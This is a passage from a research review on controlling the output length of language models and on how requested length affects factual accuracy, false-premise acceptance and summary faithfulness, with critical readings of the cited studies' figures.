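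Some models did not always complete the countdown. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers, perhaps because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

To explain why models need the markers, Xie and Lee tested how well 11 models count. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but averaged below 20% for ten-word sentences. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the question was how many "tokens" the sentence contained, but the correct answer was the number of words. A model that took the question literally and counted a long word as two tokens would have been marked wrong.

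MarkerGen's tests are a reason for caution about counting down. Llama 3.1 8B missed the target length by 27.9% on average when software inserted the number of words remaining, compared with 15.7% when it inserted the number of words so far. MarkerGen's method isn't directly comparable with Xie and Lee's, because MarkerGen inserts numbers at intervals, while Xie and Lee put one before every word, which gives the model a clear signal to stop.

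### Numbering the words and writing them out again

Plan-and-Write is another method that needs only a prompt. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) use two prompts for summaries. In one, they tell the model to list its words with a number beside each, then write the same words as a paragraph. In the other, they tell it to outline the main information, write a draft, and expand the draft to the target length while counting carefully. Neither prompt sets a word budget for sections, although the paper presents the method as a way to make models divide a budget among them.

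The researchers gave six models one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, and asked for summaries of 20 to 5,000 words. They compared the two prompts with two plain ones. The table shows the average miss for the better prompt of each kind.

| Model | Best plain prompt | Best Plan-and-Write prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% |
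| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% |

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by a wide margin. A seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, missed the requested length by 28.0% with the better new prompt and 28.1% with the better plain one. Akinfaderin and colleagues count this difference as a benefit when they conclude that five of seven models gained. Qwen also took 57% longer to answer with the new prompts in their timing test. Picking the better of two prompts after seeing the results makes both the new and the plain prompts look more accurate, and a user would not know in advance which prompt suits a model. Claude 3 Haiku missed by 29.7% with the word-by-word version, far more than with either plain prompt.

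A model judge scored summaries from the word-by-word prompt higher than those from the better plain prompt on completeness (0.85 against 0.81 out of 1) and relevance (0.87 against 0.71). Scores for correctness and faithfulness hardly changed. These results are encouraging, but they all come from summaries of one letter.

On a fiction task, a story about a boy who finds a magical book, the method controlled length worse than the plain prompt for five of the six models. One model's average miss rose from 20% with the plain prompt to 84% with the method. The story version of the method included an outline and instructions to develop the plot in proportion, but it did not make the model number its words, so the result is weak evidence about numbering.

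### Adjusted targets, repeated attempts and revisions

In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) looked for ways to control length without changing the writing itself. They had Llama 3 8B summarise video transcripts and news articles, and counted a summary as compliant if its length was within 10% of the target.

Compliance depended heavily on the unit of length. Video summaries met a 50-word target 80% of the time, a 150-character target 7% of the time, and a 50-token target less than 1% of the time. Compliance was highest for sentences and bullet points. 99% of summaries that were supposed to be one sentence long were, and at least 98.8% of bulleted summaries had the right number of bullets. But limiting the number of sentences did not keep them short. One-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in eight-sentence summaries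 averaged 22. The longer sentences hold more content but may be harder to read.

Vague length requests had some effect. Summaries averaged 162 words with no length instruction, 127 when the prompt asked for a "short" one, and 343 when it asked for a "long" one. The lengths varied too much to fill a fixed space reliably.

Retkowski and Waibel then tried four remedies:

- **Convert the unit.** Since Llama handled words better than characters, they replaced a limit of 150 characters with one of 24 words. Compliance with the original character limit rose from 7% to 52%.
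- **Adjust the target.** Llama usually wrote too little when asked for 200 words, so they asked for 250. Compliance with the 200-word target rose from 27% to 50%. The same formula turned a 100-word target into 113 and cut compliance from 84% to 62%, because Llama had needed no correction at that length.
- **Pick the best of several.** They generated three summaries and kept the one closest to the target. At 200 words, compliance rose from 27% to 53%, and with eight summaries it reached 74%.
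- **Revise.** Software measured the summary, and if it was too long or too short, the model had to rewrite it. One revision raised compliance at 200 words to 57%, and five raised it to 93%.

Picking the best of three at every revision worked even better. At 200 words, compliance reached 88% after one round of revision and over 99% after five. This method takes many more calls to the model, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights or make the model write unusual text.

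GPT-4o judged quality by comparing 100 pairs of summaries for each method and target, with one summary in each pair from the method and the other from the ordinary prompt. Picking the best of several summaries won 50% of the comparisons, revision 51% and adjusted targets 54%, all close to a tie. Converting the unit won 62%. ROUGE scores were mostly stable.

For each comparison, however, the researchers picked the 100 pairs whose lengths differed the least, so that the judge would not simply reward the longer text. This is sensible, but it leaves out the summaries that a method had shortened or lengthened the most. The result shows that the methods do not make the writing worse at a given length, but not how much content a summary loses when a revision cuts it from 300 characters to 150.

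### Training a model to count and to comply

The LARFT study, whose probes separated planning from tracking, was mainly about a training method. Zhang and colleagues used about 8,700 prompts with targets of 10 to 4,000 words. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and each reply earns a reward:

reward = 1 − (size of the miss / target), with a minimum of zero

A 150-word reply to a 200-word request therefore scores 0.75. Training makes the higher-scoring replies in each group of four more likely. At the same time, the model is asked how many words its own replies contain and trained on the correct number. The weight of this counting task falls to zero by the end of training.

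The table shows length scores on LIFEBench for targets under 4,000 words. The middle column is for models trained on the reward without the counting exercise.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Counting practice alone barely changed the scores, with Llama 3.2 3B going from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. Counting practice followed by training on the reward beat training on the reward alone by an average of 3.9 points, and doing both at once added another 3.0. Learning to count apparently helps only if the model is also trained to write to a target.

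When the researchers trained the models to imitate replies of the right length, all four scored lower on LIFEBench than before. Yuan and colleagues found that Ruler, an earlier method that also trains on examples, did well on tasks like those in its training data but missed the requested length by 45% to 78% on their tasks.

The reward ignores what a reply says, so a model could in principle earn it with padding. There is no sign of this in the automatic quality scores for long texts, which rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points out of 100 for three models and fell by half a point for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 82.5 to 74.5, while the other three models changed by less than 3 points. Zhang and colleagues say the largest loss on the general tests they discuss was about 2 points, which their own table contradicts. Training on the length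 reward alone lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 74.2, so the counting exercise probably did not cause the drop.

### Estimating the remaining length at every token

A probe only reads a model's activations, but *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar kind of prediction to steer the writing. The Length Value Model is a second, usually smaller language model that estimates, at each token, how much text remains. It learns from finished replies, where the number of remaining tokens is known at every point, so nobody has to label the data.

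The estimate is a number between −1 and 0:

value = −(1 − γ^(remaining tokens))

Here γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, the value is about −0.01 with 10 tokens left, −0.10 with 100 and −0.63 with 1,000. This scaling keeps very long replies from dominating the training, as they would if the model predicted the raw count.

As the main model writes, it proposes several likely next tokens, and the second model estimates how much text would follow each. For an exact target, the software picks the token whose estimate is closest to the length still needed. For a maximum length, it picks the token with the lowest estimate, and for a minimum, the one with the highest. In mathematical reasoning, words such as "wait" and "think" tended to raise the estimated remaining length, and "therefore" tended to lower it.

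Zhang and colleagues tested this on LIFEBench-token, a version of LIFEBench with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens instead of words. With exact targets, the highest score among the closed models from 2026 was 53.2, for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 47.8 and missed the target by an average of 131%. A reply cannot be more than 100% too short, so an average miss above 100% means that the model often wrote far too much. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow word limits, because the unit can matter a lot. Llama 3 8B's compliance fell from 80% when lengths were given in words to under 1% when they were given in tokens.

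The study also compared several remedies on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with exact token targets.

| Method | Passes | Average miss | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown prompt | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Best of eight attempts | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Length Value Model | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision with the Length Value Model | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

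The countdown prompt that helped GPT-4.1 so much made this small model slightly worse, possibly in part because Xie and Lee designed it for words, which a model can separate more easily than tokens. Revision and the Length Value Model worked best together, presumably because the Length Value Model brings the draft closer to the target length before revision starts.

Nobody checked the quality of these texts, which is a serious gap for a method that chooses words by the length they lead to, especially with minimum lengths, where it always favours the longest continuation. The evidence on content comes from mathematics. At about 200 tokens per answer, Qwen2.5-3B solved 63% of GSM8K problems when the second model steered it towards shorter solutions, and 6% with a hard token limit. The hard limit was a weak baseline because any answer it cut off counted as wrong. In a fairer test, the method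 also beat prompts that stated a token budget, at matched lengths. These results may not carry over to summaries, which have no single right answer that a shorter text can preserve.

Steering made generation 1.9 times slower, even though the software skipped the second model at about 80% of tokens, where the main model's next-token predictions had little uncertainty.

The second model can also estimate a reply's length before the reply begins. Estimates from its largest version, with 32 billion parameters, differed from the typical reply length by 9.8% for mathematics, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. This supports Dong and colleagues' finding that much of a reply's length is predictable from the prompt. It does not show whether the main model plans that length, because a separate network trained for the purpose makes the prediction.

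## Length experiments on facts recalled from memory

A model that answers without a source text relies on what it learned in training. Experimental results seem to conflict on how length affects the accuracy of such answers. In one experiment, GPT-4o made proportionally more errors in longer biographies. In another, GPT-4o and most of the other models tested accepted false stories more often when the prompt asked for a short answer. Both experiments used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a difference between versions can't explain the conflict.

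### Longer biographies contain more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, asking for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They split each text into atomic facts and had a language model check each one against a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support a fact, the model checked it against Google results.

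In biographies, factual precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The share of errors in biographies thus rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, and the number of errors rose by more because longer texts contain more facts. The table illustrates the effect with invented counts and rounded percentages.

| Illustrative biography | Atomic facts | True | False |
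|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 500 words | 100 | 90 | 10 |

If the long version repeats everything in the short one, its 80 extra facts include 71 true ones and 9 errors. A reader learns far more about the person from the long version, but anyone who plans to print it has ten errors to find instead of one.

The fact checker disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 11% of 786 facts. It also counted a fact as an error if neither Wikipedia nor Google supported it. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, and some of these may be true but hard to find online, so the real decline in precision could be smaller than reported.

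### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. The first is error propagation. A model continues from its own text, so one false statement might lead to others. To look for this, the researchers marked each fact in a biography as 0 if it was supported and 1 if it was not, and calculated the autocorrelation of these marks:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

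x_t is the mark of the fact at position t, x̄ is the average mark in that biography, and k is the distance between the two facts compared. A positive r_k means that errors tend to occur k facts apart. In an invented text of ten facts with two errors, r_1 is 0.35 if the errors are the fourth and fifth facts, and about −0.28 if they are the third and seventh.

In GPT-4o's biographies, the value was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. The small link between neighbours may not be propagation, because two atomic facts often come from the same sentence and can share a single mistake.

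The researchers also falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Factual precision | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

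The falsified first sentence made almost no difference to the rest of the output. But a wrong date of birth gives a model little basis for further errors, and most of the facts in the falsified sentences were still true. A first sentence that called Ford a surgeon would have been a harder test.

Later studies found stronger links between early and late errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared asking for several facts one at a time with asking for all of them in one long query. Almost all the models were more accurate when asked for one fact at a time. In the long answers, accuracy declined with each further fact and also dropped after several errors in a row. Long summaries similarly have more errors near the end. But a run of errors can mean that the model knows little about the subject. The autocorrelation formula largely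 avoids this problem by subtracting each biography's average.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested the effect of earlier errors in a task that needs no obscure knowledge. The model reads a string of DNA letters and writes the partner of each one, pairing A with T and C with G. The researchers replaced correct letters in the model's partial answer with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Earlier errors made the next letter less likely to be right, even though the right letter depends only on the input. The proportion of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the proportion in the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

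Errors can therefore lead to more errors, at least in long, repetitive output. Unlike a biography with one wrong date, a string of letters with many mistakes may look like a different pattern to continue. Zhao and colleagues' result probably holds for small slips in ordinary prose, but there is little reason to extend it to every kind of long answer.

### The effect of earlier text

The second explanation is that accuracy falls because the model has more text to take into account as it writes. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in around 200 words. The first section covered early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. When it was about early life, the precision of the career section was 92.5% after a short first section and 92.3% after one of around 400 words. When it was about personal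 life, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

Amit and colleagues found an effect of length in the DNA task, separate from the effect of earlier errors, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters. If something similar happens in biographies, a first section of 100 words might already have caused most of the harm, and the experiment would not have detected it. Still, an effect that levels off so early couldn't explain why precision kept falling between 200 and 500 words.

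Error rates can also change a lot while length stays about the same. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), an intervention that made token choices less risky cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 13 to 33 percentage points, with almost no change in length. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

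### Running out of well-known facts

The third explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, is that a short biography can consist of facts the model has learned well, while a longer one has to draw on less certain ones. To test this, they compared 400 words about one topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split equally between two topics. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts.

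Texts split between two topics were more accurate than texts on one topic for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. The texts were equally long, so the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic.

For example, when given 200 words for the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o wrote that he grew up in Southern California. When given 400, it added that the region was "vibrant and culturally rich" and that he encountered the entertainment industry from a young age. These additions are plausible guesses about someone who became an actor, and a writer might use them to fill space.

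Another of the paper's examples fits less well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Zhao and colleagues present this as an unsupported extra detail, but the 100-word version already mentioned the post and dated its start to February 2010. The model gave a different date in the longer version even though it had not run out of facts about the appointment.

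Facts exhaustion is still the best supported of the three explanations for biographies. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not measure which facts the model could recall reliably, and the test doesn't show how much of the original decline facts exhaustion accounts for. All the results come from one model and from texts of up to about 500 words. A newer model might be able to recall more facts and run out later. A user who needs a longer text would do better to widen the subject than to ask for more about the same thing.

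### Short answers to false questions

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, ran the experiment that seems to show the opposite. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on satirical news and joke posts in English, French and Spanish. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but the paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the Italian and French governments.

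Each model answered about 430 prompts with a neutral instruction or no instruction, and about 446 that asked for a short answer. The requests for short answers used phrases such as "in a concise manner", "in a few words" and "briefly", without specifying a number of words. Three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then voted on whether each answer presented the false story as true.

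The request for a short answer had a statistically significant effect on 11 of the 17 models. *That is all*, a news item that repeats Giskard's figures, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's resistance to false stories fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. The six models without a significant difference included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max.

These scores do not measure accuracy in general, because a model could pass some questions with a wrong answer. Those questions were sensible, and only the satirical answer was false. For example, a joke article named yoga as the second most common cause of death in the United States. A model failed such a question only if it repeated the joke.

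Model judges that prefer longer answers could have produced the same result. To check, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 verdicts on answers to concise prompts and 50 on answers to neutral ones. They found three mistakes in each group, all of the same kind. A judge bias large enough to explain a 20-point drop would almost certainly have appeared in this review. But with only 50 verdicts per group, they could have missed a bias of several points, so the evidence for the smaller drops is weaker.

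### Do rebuttals need more room?

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's blog post on these results, Dora (2025) attributes the drop to the space a good rebuttal needs. A model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right information. Without space for this, it can either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

That can't be the whole explanation, because "No such plan exists" is only four words. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, with newer models and limits of different sizes. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each contained a false claim, such as a request to analyse the effects of a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. They then reviewed each request by hand. When the request stood alone, the models nearly always corrected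 the claim or hedged. The researchers then added one element at a time and counted how often a model treated the claim as fact without hedging.

A length limit raised this share by an average of 8.9 percentage points across six models. It rose from 3.3% to 24.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1.3% to 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.7% to 9.0% for GPT-5.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero. Some of the increase probably came from answers that lost their caveats. Gemini 3 Flash's hedged acceptances fell from 8.7% to 3.0%, which could account for about a third of its rise in unhedged acceptances.

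In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the word limit from 50 to 3,000. Every prompt also contained a mild instruction against extra commentary. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim without hedging.

| Length limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |
| 50 words | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
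| 500 words | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 words | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |

In all four models, a 500-word limit did about as much harm as a 50-word limit. It should have done much less if lack of room were the problem. With a 3,000-word limit, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did even worse than with 50 words, and only GPT-5.1 did roughly as well as it had with no limit. A hard token limit capped all answers at about 1,500 words, which still left plenty of space for a correction.

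A stated length may instead make a request look like a writing assignment, with the false claim as part of the instructions. That would also explain why other features of an assignment had similar effects. A mild instruction against extra commentary raised unhedged acceptance by 10.1 points on its own, and a full task description with format, length and purpose raised it by 32.6 points.

Telling a model to check facts may not stop it from accepting false claims. Chen and colleagues added such an instruction to 134 prompts on which Qwen3.5-9B had accepted the false claim, and the model then corrected the claim on 20.5% of them. The instruction did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected the claim on 39.6% of the same prompts without it and 38.1% with it.

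### Reasoning models

Le Jeune and colleagues tested only models without built-in reasoning. A reasoning model might do better because it could work out that a claim is false before it starts on the short answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025) presents the second edition of the benchmark, which added reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but reports no new test of concise answers. The reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated outright, but no better with leading questions and subtle false premises, which are closer to the questions in the conciseness test.

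*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found a small benefit from reasoning. Models with reasoning were 2% to 11% more accurate on average, but they still left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question strongly presupposed them. The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning.

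More reasoning can also change how often a model answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers on one test of short factual questions when it reasoned for longer. In 93% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, the model declined to answer instead. With gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning produced new false answers, and 95% of those were to questions the model had declined when it reasoned less.

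None of these studies varies the length of the final answer, so they don't show whether reasoning protects a model when the user asks for a short answer. Chen and colleagues tested newer models but did not compare them with reasoning on and off.

### Why both findings can be true

The type of question probably explains most of the apparent conflict. A request for a biography of a real person has a true premise, so a short answer can keep to the best-known facts, and each extra sentence draws on less well-known ones. A question about a plan that never existed has a false premise, which the answer needs to correct first. If a model answers only "Italy", its one factual statement is false, while a longer answer that calls the story satire may contain no errors.

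This is an inference, because neither team tested both kinds of question with the same length instructions. The instructions also differed, with numerical targets in one experiment and vague requests for brevity in the other. Problems with a single right answer are a separate case. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that a brevity instruction can change which models score best on them.

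Users can't always choose a length to suit the type of question, because someone who believes a false story doesn't know that their question needs correcting. A short answer is safest when the user already knows that the person, event or agreement exists. When the question repeats a claim the user has only heard, it is better to ask first whether the claim is true, without a length limit, and then request the short version.

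### Wrong answers are often longer

Some studies compare the lengths of right and wrong answers without changing the instruction. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three collections of factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one was longer about 67% of the time for Llama and 69% for Mistral. The average length of several answers to the same question predicted errors almost as well as some much more complex detection methods.

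The researchers suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. They did not test either idea, and there are simpler explanations. They counted refusals as wrong answers, and a one-sentence refusal is longer than a correct one-word answer. Difficult questions may also produce both more errors and more explanation. The models often gave long answers when the prompts asked for brief ones, so in some cases the length may be a sign of uncertainty rather than the cause of the error.

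Comparisons between models are no more reliable as evidence about length. In *HalluScore* (2026), DeepSeek's models wrote longer answers, while Claude often reached the right answer in far fewer words. But in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests agents on legal questions, the more accurate models wrote longer answers. The paper attributes this to the models' general ability. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words.

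Statistical adjustment for length can reverse a result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared prompts for concise and verbose answers based on retrieved documents. Concise answers had higher faithfulness scores (0.823 against 0.644), but they made fewer claims that a judge could mark as unsupported. After adjustment for answer length, verbose answers scored 0.824 and concise ones 0.714. The adjusted scores are not automatically the right ones to use, because a request for brevity works largely by making the answer shorter, and adjusting for length removes part of the effect that a user would get.

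## Length experiments on summaries of a given text

A model that summarises a text does not have to recall facts, because they are in the prompt, so a length instruction affects it differently. Longer biographies probably pushed GPT-4o from facts it had learned well to ones it knew less well. In a summary, a tight cap forces the model to choose among the facts in the source, and a target longer than the material supports leads it to repeat itself, add background or invent something. A summary can also mislead by leaving out an important condition, even when the source supports every statement in it.

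### One sentence at three lengths

Suppose a press release contains the following sentence. The sentence and its three summaries are invented.

> In a 12-week study of 40 mice, a daily dose of the drug slowed memory loss in older animals, which suggests that it may help some people with dementia.

| Instruction | Summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 words | In older mice, the drug slowed memory loss and may help some people with dementia. | Omission: the dose, the number of mice and the length of the study are missing. |
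| At most 6 words | The drug slows memory loss. | Overgeneralisation: the mice are gone, and one study's result has become a general claim. |
| At least 50 words | Dementia is a serious condition that affects many families. In a 12-week study of 40 mice, a daily dose of the drug slowed memory loss in older animals, probably by reducing inflammation in the brain. This suggests that it may help some people with dementia, offering new hope to patients and their carers. | Padding, plus an invented explanation about inflammation. |

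The first summary is incomplete but faithful. The second would make most readers think of people rather than mice. The cap didn't force this, since "In mice, drug slowed memory loss" also has six words. A fact checker would probably catch the claim about inflammation in the third summary but might well pass the second, because the source does report slower memory loss. A summary can therefore get a high faithfulness score and still overgeneralise.

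### Faithfulness falls towards the end

Yang, Yoon and colleagues studied where unsupported statements occur in a summary in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025). They gave Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to four models from 2024. For each text, they asked for a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to about 30% of the source's length.

They scored the summaries in three steps:

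1. Llama 3.1 8B split each sentence into atomic facts.
2. Another model compared each fact with each part of the source and rated from 0 to 1 how well that part supported it. The fact kept its highest rating.
3. The researchers cut each summary into five parts of equal length and averaged the ratings in each part.

They then calculated what they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of the first four parts − score of the last part

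For long summaries of 7,000-token texts, Llama's five scores were 0.78, 0.79, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.67. The first four average 0.77, which is 0.10 above the fifth, so the sensitivity is 10 points. The table shows averages over all eight source lengths, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Short: first four parts | Short: last part | Long: first four parts | Long: last part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
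| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The last part scored lowest on average in every row, although the drop in Mistral's long summaries was under one point. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse in longer summaries, but this holds for only two of the four models. The drop grew from 6.6 to 8.3 points for Llama and from 5.3 to 7.2 for Qwen, but shrank from 9.7 to 8.4 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's long summaries scored lower than its shorter ones in every part, while Mistral's scored higher. In the paper's main text, the long-summary figures given for Llama are GPT-4o mini's, so the table here uses the appendix, which gives separate figures for each model.

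A score of 0.62 does not mean that 38% of the facts were invented. When GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence, it rated their overall faithfulness at 79% to 87%. The method may also underrate endings, because it compares each fact with one part of the source at a time. A closing statement that correctly combines several parts could therefore get a low score.

The long summaries were also shorter than requested. For 7,000-token texts, the prompt asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words, and the four models averaged between 751 and 925. The researchers excluded summaries with repeated sentences or paragraphs, so the scores leave out some of the worst failures. The models still had plenty of material when their faithfulness dropped, because a 7,000-token text has roughly 5,000 words. The experiment therefore doesn't test targets that are too long for the source to fill.

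### Possible causes and remedies

The decline may occur because summaries naturally put the best-supported information first. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end, so the decline is not a feature of all summaries.

The other explanation they tested is that, as a summary grows, the model relies more on its own text and less on the source. The evidence comes from attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next one. In Llama, the average weights associated with the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first or middle sentence. In Mistral, whose long summaries barely declined, the three averages were similar. This fits the explanation, but a correlation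 across two models cannot establish it.

The researchers also tried four remedies on Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token texts.

| Method | First four parts | Last part | Sensitivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise sections separately, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention, which skips part of the attention calculation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
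| A version of Llama trained to write long texts | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Token selection that favours the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Merging separate summaries nearly removed the decline and is the easiest remedy for an ordinary user to copy, since it needs only several prompts. The last method has the worst sensitivity, but it made most of the summary more faithful and left the ending unchanged. A comparison of methods therefore needs the scores themselves as well as the difference between them.

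### A 50-word limit on Arabic summaries

If summaries tend to become less faithful as they go on, a word limit might help by ending them sooner. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) tested such a limit in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*. Six models summarised 100 Arabic texts with no limit, and five of them did so again with a limit of 50 words. Five model judges then labelled each summary as accurate, inaccurate or not a summary.

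The rate of unfaithful summaries fell from 7.2% to 5.0% overall, and from 9.0% to 5.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Alotaibi and colleagues present this reduction of about 30% as evidence that length limits make summaries more faithful, but their tables give reason to doubt this. The next table gives the number of unfaithful verdicts on the five models that wrote under both conditions. Each judge gave 500 verdicts per condition.

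| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 11 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| Jais-70B | 89 | 91 |

The entire improvement comes from one judge, Llama. The other four gave 115 unfaithful verdicts in 2,000 without the limit and 115 with it. Llama may have detected real errors that the others missed, or it may have marked longer summaries down for some other reason. There is no way to tell which, because the researchers looked through about 100 outputs informally but did not measure how often the judges agreed with people.

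As a judge, Jais-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, rejected 15.67% of summaries written without the limit and 18.2% of those written with it. The paper mistakes these figures for Jais's own rate as a writer and says that the model became less faithful under the limit. Jais's rate as a writer was 6.8% without a limit, and it wrote no summaries with one. Most of the rise in its rejections is due to a change in the writers it judged, from six without the limit to five with it. On the same five writers, Jais rejected 17.8% of summaries without the limit and 18.2% with it.

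Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong. This is a serious problem because their judges gave one verdict per summary. If every fact had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 18% of summaries with 20 facts would contain an error, but only 5% of those with five facts. The short summaries would look much better even though each statement was just as likely to be false. The researchers argue that the effect can't be purely statistical, partly because Jais got worse, but that argument relies on the misread figures.

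They also measured completeness. Models extracted factual claims from each article and checked how many the summary supported. ALLaM, another Arabic model, wrote the most complete summaries, with an average score of 0.465, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.396 and Jais at 0.209. The paper cites a score of 0.798 for ALLaM as a sign that a faithful model can keep the essential information within a limit, but that is the average score ALLaM gave as a judge. GPT-4o gave the same summaries an average of 0.144, so the scores depend heavily on the judge. The paper also doesn't report completeness separately for limited and unlimited summaries, so readers can't tell from these scores what the limit removed.

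### Lost qualifiers

The three main studies of lost qualifiers, such as "in mice" or "may", show that models often drop them when they rewrite or summarise. None of these studies varied a word limit, so they don't show how much of the loss a limit causes. A controlled test of overgeneralisation would give a model the same text with several word limits and count how often the summaries keep such phrases.

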